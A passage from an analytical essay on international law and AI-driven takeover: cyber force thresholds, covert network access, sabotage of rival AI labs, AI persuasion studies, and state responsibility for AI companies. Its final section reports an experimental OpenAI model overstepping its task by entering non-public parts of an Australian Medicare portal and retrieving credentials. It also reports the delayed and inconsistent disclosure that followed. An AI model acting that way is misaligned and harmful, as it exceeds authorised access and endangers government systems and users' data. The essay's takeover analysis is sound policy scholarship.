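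Britain's view suits a country whose intelligence agencies hack foreign networks, but France has such agencies too. Almost every state able to spy through computers does so, including many that say sovereignty is a binding rule. This practice weakens the claim that customary law forbids all intrusion. It is weaker evidence about operations that disable systems, because fewer states carry them out and almost none openly defend them.

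### No agreed threshold

UN members have agreed since 2013 that international law, including the Charter, applies to what states do with computers, but they have not agreed on when a cyber operation counts as a use of force. A working group open to all members met from 2021 to July 2025, and the first draft of its final report contained a version of the scale and effects test. Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism* reports that the European Union, Britain, Australia, South Korea and others supported the sentence, and that it was removed after objections from Russia, Cuba, Iran and others. According to Gronke and Steinbrecher, Israel, which is aligned with the West, also resisted such language.

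The final report says that an operation below the threshold of force may still violate sovereignty or the rule of non-intervention. This statement is weaker than it seems, because a state that shares Britain's view can read "sovereignty" as a principle rather than a rule.

A permanent UN body, the Global Mechanism, has replaced the working group. It held its first full session in July 2026 and spent part of one day on international law, according to *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. States remained split over new rules. *Всемирный механизм в действии*, a report on the session in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, says that Russia and several other states want legally binding rules, while most Western states, led by the United States, want voluntary ones.

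The Mechanism has two specialist groups, one on threats to critical infrastructure and one on helping states build their defences. Global Partners Digital (2026) listed their meetings for 7 to 11 December 2026. An early plan included a third group, on international law. The United States opposed it because some governments had said they would use it to seek new binding obligations, and the European Union and China objected for other reasons. States are therefore unlikely to agree on a common definition of force soon.

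Without a UN definition, lawyers rely on what individual governments say. In *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*, Khotcholava (2026) counts only 37 states that have published positions. The National's *When does a cyber attack count as an act of war?* (2026) puts the number at more than 100, probably because it includes states covered by the joint African and European positions. A study covered in Scottish Legal News' *States urged to clarify legal weight of cyber positions* found that the legal value of the published statements is uncertain.

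Governments can also condemn an operation without saying which rule it broke. In July 2026 NATO's council called Russian cyber operations against its members a breach of international law, Interfax-Ukraine reported. That could mean a breach of any of the four rules. Such wording keeps an alliance united, but it adds little to the law on force.

### Stuxnet and wiped data

Stuxnet is the easiest real case to classify as force. It destroyed centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, at Natanz in Iran. Most experts believe that the United States and Israel built it, though neither has admitted this. A missile strike that destroyed the same machines would clearly have been a use of force, even if it killed no one, and the Tallinn experts agreed that Stuxnet was one too.

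They disagreed about whether Stuxnet was also an armed attack. The National classes it as one, along with the hacking that cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine in December 2015. That classification is doubtful in both cases. The Ukrainian power cut affected about 230,000 customers and lasted a few hours, which is far less harm than an operation by regular troops would normally cause. Stuxnet did more lasting damage, but Iran did not publicly claim a right to use force in response.

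States have been more cautious about operations that destroy data. In June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and made the data on their computers unreadable. Ports stopped handling containers and factories stopped production. The White House later estimated the total damage at about $10 billion, more than many bombing raids cause. But most of the computers were not physically damaged, and the victims could use them again after reinstalling the software.

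The United States and Britain blamed the Russian military for NotPetya in February 2018, but neither called it a use of force. Britain said the operation had shown disregard for Ukrainian sovereignty, three months before Wright denied that sovereignty was a separate rule in cyberspace. The scale of the damage would support calling NotPetya a use of force on the Dutch view, but its lack of physical effects counts against that on the more common view. *Elements of use of force* argues that an act which neither targets nor damages a person or an object probably falls outside the prohibition, and lawyers disagree about whether data is an object.

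Stopping a service raises the same problem. If an operation disables a hospital's systems and patients die as a result, most states would count it as force. Closing a country's banks for a week would cause widespread hardship but no physical damage. Britain would probably call that prohibited intervention rather than force, provided the attacker was trying to coerce the government, and France might call it force if enough of the economy stopped.

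### What AI changes

An AI leader could put far more skilled labour into such operations than anyone else, because it could run many copies of its best system at once. The law on cyber operations does not yet account for this. Yang (2025) observes in *Applying International Law to AI in the Military Domain* that the UN talks have not necessarily emphasised AI, although it can greatly increase the speed and scope of cyber operations. At the July 2026 session, many delegates described AI as a force multiplier for attackers, but some wanted to leave AI to other UN forums.

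The legal test depends only on what an operation did, so more speed and scope would not change it, though they could make more operations possible. Human hackers can seldom disable a whole army or remain in every ministry's networks for years without making a mistake, so governments have had little reason to decide how the law applies to such operations.

### Disabling a rival's weapons

Suppose an AI leader made a rival's missiles, aircraft and air defences unusable overnight, without injuring anyone or physically damaging any equipment. Forethought lists this kind of bloodless disarmament among the things a first AGI project might do.

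France has come nearest to answering whether disabling another state by cyber operations is a use of force. In its 2019 position, it said that penetrating military systems to compromise French defence capabilities could be a use of force. France weighs factors such as the intended effects and the nature of the target, so an operation against an army can count as force even if it destroys nothing.

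The scale and effects test can support the same answer, because some physical uses of force do little damage. Russian troops took Crimea in 2014 almost without bloodshed, by surrounding Ukrainian bases until the soldiers inside gave up. Most governments regarded that as a use of force. If remote disarmament is more like the taking of Crimea than an air raid, the lack of damage matters much less.

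A lawyer on the other side would reply that the Ukrainian soldiers gave up because armed men surrounded them. Remote disarmament involves no soldiers and no immediate threat of violence, and Koh's examples all involved death or destruction. The National defends this stricter reading, arguing that hacking into even critical systems is not force unless it causes destruction. It warns that a looser definition would give strong states more excuses to attack.

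That worry is reasonable for ordinary hacking but less convincing when an operation disarms a whole country. Such an operation would be highly invasive, target the armed forces and have a state behind it, so most of the other factors would point towards force. A state that can no longer defend itself has also arguably lost more than one that has had a few buildings bombed.

If the operation were not force, it would very likely be prohibited intervention. A state may decide freely how to defend itself, and disabling its weapons takes away that choice. This fits Milanovic's idea of coercion as a loss of control over one's own affairs. A lawyer who recognises only coercion by threats might disagree, because the leader has demanded nothing. States that treat sovereignty as a binding rule would also find a breach of it, since national defence is a function of government.

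The choice between these rules matters most to the victim's allies. They may fight on its behalf only if it has suffered an armed attack, and a disarmed state can do little fighting itself. If the operation was only an intervention, the victim could take only countermeasures, and lawyers disagree about whether its allies could take them too. A leader that disabled a state's weapons without visible damage might therefore also prevent allies from lawfully using force to defend it.

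The law is also unclear about how long the effects must last. Article 2(4) does not require permanent damage, and permanence is not among the eight factors. A state whose missiles fail for an hour during a crisis might be as helpless as one whose missiles never work again. But a state whose weapons worked again the next morning would find it harder to convince others that it had suffered an attack.

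Nuclear-armed states might respond to a cyber operation before it is settled whether the operation was a use of force. The United States said in 2018 that it might consider using nuclear weapons in response to a significant non-nuclear attack on its nuclear forces or the systems that control them. It did not limit this to attacks that cause physical damage.

### Keeping hidden access to a government's networks

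The second operation would give the leader hidden access to a rival's government networks. The leader could read cabinet papers, military plans and negotiating positions for years, and could alter or shut down systems whenever it chose. Until it did so, the networks would work normally.

Most lawyers would not call gaining access to another state's networks a use of force in itself. International law does not generally forbid spying, though spying may involve acts that break other rules. In 2020 American officials discovered that hackers had used a software company, SolarWinds, to enter the networks of at least nine federal agencies. The United States blamed Russian intelligence and imposed sanctions, but it did not call the intrusion a use of force.

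Access that would allow sabotage is more worrying than access that only allows reading. American agencies reported in February 2024 that Chinese state hackers had entered the networks of power, water and transport operators, in some cases at least five years earlier. The agencies concluded that the hackers were preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis. China denied it. According to Digital Watch, the United States raised such preparations in the UN talks of July 2025, but states did not reach consensus on the issue, so it was left out of the final report.

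The ban on threats of force does not easily cover this kind of preparation. A threat normally has to be communicated to the state it targets, so a leader that hides its access has not made one. If the leader revealed the access and demanded a change of policy, the demand would be prohibited intervention. It would also be an unlawful threat if using the access as threatened would amount to force. The law is therefore clearest once the leader uses its access openly, when the victim may no longer be able to resist.

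Whether the access is unlawful before then depends mainly on the dispute about sovereignty. Under the African Union's position, it is unlawful from the first intrusion, and the same is probably true under France's. On the British view, it breaks no rule unless the leader is coercing the government. For the Tallinn experts, the answer would probably have depended on whether the leader interfered with the work of government or only watched it.

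One could argue that long-term control of another state's computer systems should be treated more severely than spying. The UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression includes keeping troops in another country after that country's permission has expired, even if they never fire a shot. An AI leader able to shut down every ministry might have as much power over a government as a foreign garrison. But no state has published a position that goes this far, and many would hesitate to, because their own intelligence services' operations could then count as aggression.

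A hidden intruder with control over a government's systems could also change its decisions without threatening anyone, for example by delaying an order or altering the figures ministers rely on. This is coercion only if a government can be coerced without knowing it. That seems possible if coercion means losing control, but not if it requires a threat. Either way, a government that never discovers the intrusion cannot complain about it.

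### Halting a rival's AI development

The third operation would stop a rival from catching up. If the leader destroyed the rival's chips or caused a fire at a data centre, Stuxnet would be a close precedent and the operation would be a use of force. Article 2(4) makes no exception for attacks on strategically dangerous programmes. Before Stuxnet, the Security Council had ordered Iran to suspend uranium enrichment but had not authorised sabotage. It has given no similar order about AI.

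The leader could get the same result without damaging equipment or hurting anyone, by deleting the rival's models or interfering with its research so that new systems kept turning out worse than they should. On the more common reading of the scale and effects test, this would probably not be force. A government relying on the Dutch position could point to the economic loss, but it would struggle to quantify it. If AI progress were fast enough, the victim might lose its independence because of a six-month delay, yet the only loss it could prove might be the price of a few failed training runs.

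Intervention is the more promising charge. A state is free to choose its own economic and technological policy, so a government whose national AI programme was sabotaged could say the leader had taken that choice away. The charge is weaker if the target is a private company, as most leading AI developers are. The leader could say it had harmed a business without coercing any government, and the victim could reply that its security depended on that business. Neither the Nicaragua judgment nor the British list of protected areas settles the point, though an attack on a large enough company could threaten economic stability.

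A breach of sovereignty would be easier to show, at least for states that accept sovereignty as a rule that cyber operations can break. The leader would have altered or destroyed something on another state's territory, which goes well beyond surveillance. Many states would find a breach if the systems had stopped working, even without physical damage. Britain does not accept the rule, so it would have to rely on the prohibition of intervention.

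A cyber operation that falls below the threshold of force might still break other rules. CCDCOE's *Use of force*, an entry in its online guide to cyber law, mentions a possible duty not to attack critical infrastructure. UN members agreed on a voluntary version in 2015. According to UNIDIR, some delegates at the July 2026 session included data centres in the infrastructure they worried could be disrupted. A state that listed its AI data centres as critical could therefore accuse a saboteur of breaking a UN commitment, but not of breaking a binding rule on that ground alone.

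The leader could also spread the sabotage over many small operations, each too minor to count as a use of force. Some governments, including France, think that a series of linked attacks can add up to an armed attack. The National says that no court has endorsed this view for cyber operations and warns that accepting it would make retaliation easier to justify. The same warning applies if weaker states sabotage the leader. Adding up the attacks would help a state facing constant sabotage only if it could recognise the attacks, and a laboratory whose experiments kept failing might conclude that its researchers had made mistakes.

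## Would gaining control through persuasion and information be unlawful?

Persuading another country is generally lawful, however one-sided the result. International law forbids a few methods, such as altering votes, and lawyers disagree about whether it also forbids large-scale deception. An AI leader that relied on open argument would probably break no rule that most states accept.

Persuasion is the hardest case because the law uses consent to tell lawful changes from unlawful ones, and persuasion produces consent. An act breaches the rule of non-intervention only if it is coercive, and voters who change their minds after hearing an argument have not been coerced. States have always tried to influence one another. The United States has broadcast Voice of America around the world for decades, and South Korea has aimed loudspeakers at the North. A ban on all foreign influence would cover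 both, along with much ordinary diplomacy.

### Where influence might become unlawful

Lawyers have proposed three tests for when influence becomes unlawful. The most widely accepted is whether it removes a choice altogether. Changing the vote count does this, because the voters no longer decide the result. According to CCDCOE's *Prohibition of intervention*, Australia counts depriving a state of control over its own affairs as coercion, but even this broad view does not include persuasion or propaganda alone.

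A stricter rule would forbid large-scale deception. *Strengthening International Norms on Cyber Election Interference*, an article in the Cambridge International Law Journal, counts disinformation that undermines confidence in elections as coercion. Some lawyers would go further and forbid foreign control over the information a people uses to form its opinions. But politicians mislead their own voters too, so a court would have to decide how much foreign deception is too much.

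The third proposal replaces coercion with self-determination, and it came out of the argument over Russia's conduct in 2016.

### Russia and the 2016 American election

Russian intelligence officers stole emails from the Democratic National Committee and from the chairman of Hillary Clinton's campaign, and WikiLeaks published them before the 2016 presidential election. Russians posing as Americans also spread political material on social media. President Barack Obama accused Russia of violating "established international norms of behavior" but did not say that it had broken international law. Ohlin (2017) suggests in *Did Russian Cyber-Interference in the 2016 Election Violate International Law?* that the Obama administration may have wanted to keep the option of doing something similar.

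Ohlin, an American law professor, found that none of the usual rules clearly applied. Stealing the emails was spying, which international law does not generally forbid. A human rights treaty protects private correspondence, but the United States denies that most of it applies to a state's actions abroad. Coercion normally involves a threat, and it was hard to identify anyone who had been threatened. Ohlin considered looser definitions, including one from a 2012 US Supreme Court ruling that withdrawing a voluntary benefit can be coercive. He still thought it unclear whether the interference was coercive, though he considered it certainly "corrosive" to democracy. Tampering with the vote count would have been plainly unlawful, but there was no public evidence of it.

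Other lawyers disagree with Ohlin about coercion. According to the ILA Reporter's review of his later book, Michael Schmitt and Ido Kilovaty are more willing than he is to treat election interference as prohibited intervention.

Ohlin argues that the victim of Russia's election interference was the American people, not the American state. An election expresses what a people wants, and Russia tried to replace that with what it wanted. That would violate the people's right of self-determination even if no one had coerced them.

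The hardest objection to answer is that only the election result can show what a people wants. Ohlin proposes asking how the vote would have gone without the interference, which is the weakest part of his case. Fewer than 80,000 votes in three states decided the 2016 US presidential election, so many things could have tipped it, and American intelligence agencies did not assess whether Russia's interference did. Another objection is that the United States has also interfered in foreign elections, but Ohlin answers that one violation does not make another lawful.

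Ohlin's *Election Interference* later proposed keeping outsiders from taking part in elections and making social media more transparent. This approach is easier to apply because it depends on who is speaking and whether they hide their identity, so nobody has to prove that they changed the result. The table applies the three proposed lines to four kinds of influence.

| Act by a foreign state | Does it remove choice? | Does it deceive on a large scale? | Does it violate self-determination, on Ohlin's view? |
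|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the vote count | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Posing as thousands of local citizens online | No | Yes | Yes |
| Publishing a party's stolen but genuine emails | No | Doubtful, because the emails are real | Yes, as part of a wider campaign |
| Openly arguing for a candidate | No | No, if the claims are true | No: he accepts that Vladimir Putin could have endorsed Donald Trump on television |

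### What governments say

Governments agree mainly about tampering with the electoral process itself. ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations* summarises a survey of positions up to early 2026, which found that 27 of NATO's 32 members had taken a position, alone or through the European Union. These members agree that election interference by a state can be prohibited intervention, and their usual example is cyber tampering.

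Germany has said that disinformation could also qualify if it incited riots that disrupted an election. New Zealand gives the example of a long disinformation campaign that seriously undermines the response to a pandemic. Both examples involve much more than changed opinions. On the separate rule of sovereignty, a Völkerrechtsblog post found that Canada, Germany, Norway and Switzerland all treat elections as a function of government, but that only Switzerland referred to disinformation. The post found no consensus on any interference milder than altering the count or preventing an orderly vote.

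The African Union's position, quoted by CCDCOE, treats an attempted intervention as unlawful even if it fails, so a victim state would not have to show that the attempt changed anything. But it also presumes that diplomatic discussions are not coercive, which would protect an AI leader that persuaded other governments in private.

Developing and communist states once tried to ban foreign propaganda more broadly. In 1981 the UN General Assembly declared that states must not use "hostile propaganda" to interfere in one another's affairs. The United States and most of its allies voted against the declaration, so it is poor evidence of a rule that binds all states.

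States can also protect their elections under their own law. In December 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence reports described a coordinated TikTok campaign for Călin Georgescu, who had unexpectedly won the round. The court relied on Romania's constitution and did not have to decide whether Russia had broken international law. The extent of Russia's involvement is still disputed. Lipovský's *Suitability of the Principle of Non-Intervention to Regulate Cyber Information Operations* notes that scholars differ widely on whether the international rule against intervention suits such cases.

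### When consent makes control lawful

A government may invite foreign troops into its country, as Mali invited France in 2013 to fight jihadist groups. It may also give up territory by treaty. Anyone who can obtain valid consent can therefore get much of what conquerors fought for without breaking the ban on conquest.

It matters legally who consented. In 1968 the Soviet Union claimed that Czechoslovak leaders had invited its invasion, but the request came from a few hardline communists, and the country's actual leadership condemned the invasion.

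How another state obtained the consent also matters in law. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may escape a treaty if another negotiating state obtained its consent by fraud or by bribing its representative. This rule could apply to an AI leader that lied to a government during negotiations, though states have hardly ever relied on it. It would be much harder to apply to a leader that had spent the previous ten years changing what the population believed.

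### The Crimean referendum

Russia cited a referendum and a letter as evidence of consent to its takeover of Crimea in 2014. The letter, from Viktor Yanukovych, the Ukrainian president who had fled Kyiv that February, asked for Russian troops.

On 27 February, armed men seized Crimea's parliament. While they held the building, deputies made Sergei Aksyonov prime minister, although his party had won only about 4% of the vote at the last regional election. In the referendum on 16 March, voters could choose to join Russia or to restore a 1992 constitution that gave Crimea more autonomy within Ukraine, but not to keep things as they were. Officials reported that 97% had voted to join Russia, on a turnout of 83%. Russia signed a treaty of accession two days later.

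Most states that voted at the UN rejected the result. In its resolution, the General Assembly said that the referendum had no validity and noted that Ukraine had not authorised it. The Venice Commission, a group of constitutional lawyers who advise the Council of Europe, also noted that there were soldiers in public places and that the vote took place only ten days after the final decision to hold it. Yanukovych no longer governed the country, so his invitation carried little weight. Putin at first denied that the soldiers were Russian, which was hard to reconcile with the claim that Ukraine's president had invited them.

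The soldiers were so important to the case against Russia because much of the Crimeans' consent may have been real, and without the troops it would have been much harder to dismiss the referendum as a sham. In a Ukrainian poll from February 2014, 41% of Crimeans wanted Ukraine and Russia to become one state. In a Pew survey that April, 91% called the referendum free and fair. However, 41% is far below the 97% reported in the referendum, and people living under occupation may not have answered Pew honestly.

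If a foreign AI campaign had persuaded Crimeans to leave Ukraine and they had voted for it peacefully, other states could still have objected that Ukraine had not agreed, since international law gives regions no general right to secede. But international law does not generally forbid declarations of independence either, according to the International Court of Justice's 2010 advisory opinion on Kosovo. The Court said some earlier declarations had been unlawful because they were connected with unlawful force or other very serious violations.

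Ukraine would have kept its legal title to Crimea unless it chose to give it up, which its constitution allows only through a national referendum. A leader persuasive enough to win over the Crimeans might also win over the rest of Ukraine. If Ukrainians voted to let Crimea go, self-determination would be almost the only objection left, and the voters could reply that they had exercised it by voting.

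### How consent affects support for an intervention

Local consent also makes Americans more willing to support an intervention, even one that is likely to succeed with few civilian deaths. Dill and colleagues measured this effect by asking 3,360 Americans to imagine a country called Esor whose government threatened a minority, the Braam, with ethnic cleansing. Each respondent saw five pairs of American plans to rescue the Braam, chose one plan from each pair and rated both. The plans varied at random in how many Braam consented, how many civilians would probably die on each side, and how likely the mission was to succeed. This allowed the researchers to separate the effect of consent from the effects of expected deaths and the chance of success.

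Respondents were 19 percentage points more likely to choose a plan if almost all the Braam consented than if almost none did. Raising the chance of success from 50% to 95% had the same effect. Respondents were 24 points less likely to choose a plan expected to cause 2,000 deaths among the Braam than one expected to cause none. Near-universal consent also raised a plan's rating by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. Support rose steadily with consent, with no jump once a majority agreed.

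The scenario was a rescue, so the effect might be smaller for an intervention that served the leader's own interests. Respondents were also told the level of consent as a fact, while real governments only claim to have it. But if a leader could persuade the local population, its claim that they had agreed would be true. The leader's own citizens might then have little objection, even if they oppose imposing control on unwilling people.

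### How persuasive AI is so far

The best evidence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with an AI system or a human who tried to persuade them, and then rated the policy again. They were not told whether they were chatting with an AI or a human. The AI systems moved their ratings about 13 points further than a chat about a non-political topic did.

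| Human persuaders | Effect in points | AI's advantage in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

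The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. It wrote 294-word replies almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When limited to human speed and length, the AI did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. If that holds more widely, a leader in AI could stop lying and lose little persuasive power, so a rule against deception would not restrain it much.

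Most of the effect faded. In September 2026 the researchers surveyed 2,782 participants again, typically ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The AI's effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months.

A lasting shift of two points might decide a close election if a campaign reached enough voters, but it is far too small to make a people give up control of its government. The participants were paid volunteers discussing single policies, and nobody was arguing the other side. In a real contest, rivals would respond, perhaps with their own AI.

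Labour would no longer limit such a campaign. A 14-minute conversation with each of 50 million voters would take nearly 12 million hours, or about 6,000 people working full time for a year, and a leader with enough computing power could hold those conversations in days. Getting people to take part would be harder, though less so for a company whose assistant they already used every day. Hackenburg and colleagues report that labelling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive. Their experiments did not test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. The last experiment ended in May 2026, and nobody knows how much more persuasive later systems will become.

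### Could a people freely choose to be controlled?

Suppose an AI leader used only open and truthful argument, and a country's voters kept electing governments that did what the leader wanted. The argument that this violates self-determination starts from the idea that a people must be able to go on choosing. If the leader can reliably produce whatever result it wants, an election reflects only the leader's wishes. One could test for this by asking whether people's votes change whenever the leader's wishes change. This test doesn't require knowing what the people would otherwise have chosen, so it avoids the main weakness in Ohlin's argument about 2016.

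The law already deals to some extent with how a people forms its opinion. In 1960 the UN General Assembly said that a dependent territory may join another state only if its people choose this freely, through "informed and democratic processes" and with full knowledge of what will change. If a people must be informed when it makes a single decision to give up its independence, it seems odd for the law not to cover an outsider's influence on its opinions over decades.

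The argument against a rule prohibiting control gained through persuasion is that people get all their political opinions from somewhere, often from abroad. Foreign preachers, economists and revolutionaries have changed whole countries, and nobody says those countries lost the right to govern themselves. If voters have heard the arguments and are content with their choice, outsiders who declare it invalid are the ones denying them self-determination. Governments could also use such a rule to cancel any election they lost. The persuaded people would not complain, so to enforce the rule, other states would have to tell them that their opinions were not their own.

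That reply works well as long as people can hear other views and change their minds. It is much weaker if the leader's systems also decide which other views they hear. But a court would then need a test for whether a people had been persuaded or brought under control, and no state has proposed one.

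## Do the rules bind AI companies and the acts of AI systems?

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter binds states. A company that attacked a country on its own initiative would break the criminal law of the places it damaged, but on the usual view it would not break the Charter. Some lawyers think the customary ban on force also covers non-state actors, though Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, notes that others dispute this. Private companies build most of the leading AI systems, so how far the ban reaches their conduct depends largely on when a state is legally responsible for a company's acts.

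### When a company's act is its state's act

States are generally not responsible for private conduct, as the World Economic Forum's *International law cannot keep up with cyber-criminals* (2019) explains. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility set out the exceptions.

A state is responsible for the acts of its own organs, such as its army, ministries and intelligence agencies, even when they exceed their orders. If a government turned its leading AI laboratory into a ministry, the state would be responsible for the laboratory's acts too, but owning shares in the laboratory would not be enough. A state is also responsible for what a private body does when using governmental powers delegated to it by law. If a company had a legal mandate to run national cyber defences, the state would be responsible for that work but not for the company's sale of chatbots.

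A state is also responsible for the acts of people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice defined control narrowly in the Nicaragua case. The United States supported the contras and even helped choose their targets, but the Court did not hold it responsible for their abuses of civilians, because the United States did not have "effective control" of those operations. By that standard, an AI company could take public money and hold large military contracts and still be acting for itself, unless officials directed the particular operation.

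Finally, a state can become responsible for a private act by adopting it afterwards. Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, apparently without orders. Iran's leaders then endorsed the seizure and decided to keep the hostages, and the Court held that this made the continuing occupation Iran's own act. Praising the seizure would not have been enough. Similarly, if an AI company disarmed a foreign army without orders, and its government then took over the operation and used it to dictate terms, the government would become responsible.

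These tests give a government a reason to keep its leading AI company at arm's length, because it can then benefit from what the company does without being legally responsible for it.

### The East India Company

A company has conquered a country before. The English East India Company received its royal charter in 1600, and later charters let it raise troops and make war on non-Christian rulers. It defeated the ruler of Bengal in 1757 and gained the right to collect the province's taxes in 1765. By the early nineteenth century it had about 200,000 soldiers and controlled much of India.

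Britain took responsibility for the company gradually. Parliament began to regulate the company's rule in 1773, after the company nearly went bankrupt, and in 1784 put it under a board of ministers. The 1784 law also declared that schemes of conquest in India were repugnant to the nation's honour, but the company's governors went on conquering. In 1813 Parliament asserted the Crown's sovereignty over the company's territories, and in 1858, after a great rebellion, the Crown began governing them directly.

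Under today's rules, Britain would have been responsible for the East India Company's wars from the start, because the company fought them with powers the Crown had delegated. An AI company has no charter granting it such powers. Britain took a century after the company's victory in Bengal to replace the company's rule with its own, and an AI company might outgrow its government's control much faster.

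### The duty to prevent harm

Even if a company's act is not its state's act, the state may have broken a separate duty by failing to stop it. In its 1949 judgment on the mines in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice also held Albania responsible for the damage to the British ships and the deaths of more than 40 sailors. Nobody proved who had laid the mines, but the Court concluded that Albania must have known about them. It said that a state may not knowingly allow its territory to be used to violate other states' rights.

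The duty covers harm done by companies. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible for damage to land in Washington State caused by fumes from a private smelter in British Columbia.

Governments disagree about whether the duty binds them in cyberspace. France and the Netherlands say it does, while the United States has doubted it. The Tallinn Manual accepts the duty but applies it only to operations with serious consequences for the victim state. The state that owes the duty must also know about the operation and be able to do something about it before the duty applies.

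The knowledge requirement could give governments a reason not to examine their companies' AI systems. A government that tests these systems before release will find it harder to plead ignorance than one that regulates nothing. Environmental law partly addresses this problem, because the Court held in 2010 that states must also adopt suitable rules for private operators and enforce them. No court has yet applied that reasoning to AI.

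A state that breaks this duty is responsible for failing to prevent the harm. It has not itself used force or conquered anyone.

### Could one company outgrow the world?

In his essay for Forethought, Davidson asks whether a company, rather than a country, could outgrow the rest of the world. It would first need a monopoly on frontier AI. It might get one by automating its research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's AI chips, or by sabotaging its rivals. It would then control nearly all of the world's cognitive labour, but not the factories and machines needed to put it to use. Everyone else would own about $400 trillion of physical capital, far more than the company could buy.

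The company would therefore have to build machines that could build more machines, and do it before a competitor caught up. Davidson supposes that it acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and then has nine months left. If that capital doubles every month, it grows to $1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion, more than everyone else has.

The result depends almost entirely on the doubling time. Davidson himself estimates that physical capital would double about once a year soon after AGI. At that rate, $1 trillion would grow to only about $1.7 trillion in nine months (2^0.75 ≈ 1.68). Reaching $400 trillion would take almost nine years, even if nobody else's capital grew.

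Davidson thinks the scenario is possible but unlikely, because the company would need a strong monopoly, very fast replication and a government that did not interfere. He later added that faster doubling seemed more plausible if the company had the far better AI that might follow an intelligence explosion. A company is also easier to coordinate than a country and can more easily refuse trades that would help others catch up.

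The home government would have strong reasons to step in, because the company could use its factories to make weapons. The government would also start with the advantage in hard power that Forethought's note on world government describes, and Article 2(4) would not stop it from sending troops into the company's data centres at home. The company would probably resist by lobbying, going to court and making the government depend on its services.

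If the government took over the company, the company's later acts would be acts of the state, and Article 2(4) would apply to them. If the company took over the government, the law on revolutions might apply. Under that law, a state is responsible for what rebels did before they became its government, and a lawyer could argue that it should also be responsible for what the company did before it took power.

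### Acts that nobody ordered

An AI system might also attack another country without anyone intending it. If an army deployed the system, the deployment is clearly an act of the state. Buchan asks whether the state has used force when the attack was unintended.

Most writers think that a use of force must be intentional, and they usually require an intention to use force against the particular state that suffers. On this view, a state has not used force if it meant only to spy but its software wrecked the network it was watching, or if it aimed at one country and hit another.

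Buchan disagrees, and much of the dispute concerns an incident in 1999, when an American aircraft using an outdated map bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's war against Yugoslavia. Supporters of the intention requirement cite as evidence that China did not expressly accuse the United States of breaking the ban on force. Buchan replies that China called the bombing a violation of international law "[w]hether deliberate or not", and that Russia and Iraq said it violated the UN Charter. The episode is weak evidence for either side, because none of the three governments said which rule of the Charter they meant.

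Recent statements on cyber operations support Buchan better. Australia and New Zealand count effects that are "intended or reasonably expected". Buchan adds that no published position requires intention. That silence is weak evidence, though, because most governments were explaining how much harm counts as force and probably weren't thinking about accidents. Buchan also argues that it is very hard to prove what a state intended. Requiring proof of intention would leave many victims of malfunctioning AI without a claim.

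Buchan does not want states to be responsible for every accident, so he requires a causal link between the state's conduct and the harm. The harm must be one that would not have happened without that conduct, which is easy to show when the state deployed the system. The link must also be close enough that it is fair to hold the state responsible. Norway asks whether the link was direct, and the United States asks whether it was "proximate". Buchan prefers to ask whether a reasonable state would have foreseen the harm.

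Suppose a surveillance drone crashes in a storm and kills someone in the country it was monitoring. The state that sent the drone is responsible if forecasters had predicted the storm, but not if the storm was a freak event. If a state deploys an AI system without testing it properly, Buchan thinks the state should have foreseen almost anything the system then does. A hacker who takes over the system breaks the chain of causation only if the state had good reason to think the system was secure.

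Buchan distinguishes this test from negligence because a state that took every reasonable precaution is still responsible if the harm remained foreseeable. In practice the two tests will often give the same result, because careful testing also gives a state grounds to say that it could not have foreseen the harm.

Buchan's last example is software that a state sends to copy another state's data and that decides by itself to delete the data or shut down networks. He believed that AI had not yet reached this stage. He argues that states should not deploy a system unless they are reasonably confident how it will behave, and that a state that deploys one anyway should be responsible for any force that results. This is partly a proposal for what the law should be, and he says he wants to avoid an accountability gap. The standard would be demanding for an AI leader, because a government that knew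 its systems sometimes exceeded their instructions could hardly claim that the next case was unforeseeable.

### The Australian portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI model did part of what Buchan had imagined. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) relays the company's account. OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model for internal use, which did not have all the safeguards in its public products. It had asked the model to find out how much the government spent per person in the state of Victoria on medicines for skin conditions. The model gained access to non-public parts of a website for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote some files. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records.

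Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) dates the breach to 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI had recorded it internally by 12 August but did not tell Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days later. In the email, OpenAI said there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, which conflicts with the company's later account.

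Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, made the breach public in late September after complaining to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reports that Albanese said the company had taken "way too long" to tell his government, and that an inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. His deputy, Richard Marles, called the situation "fundamentally unacceptable" but described the impact as relatively minor, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

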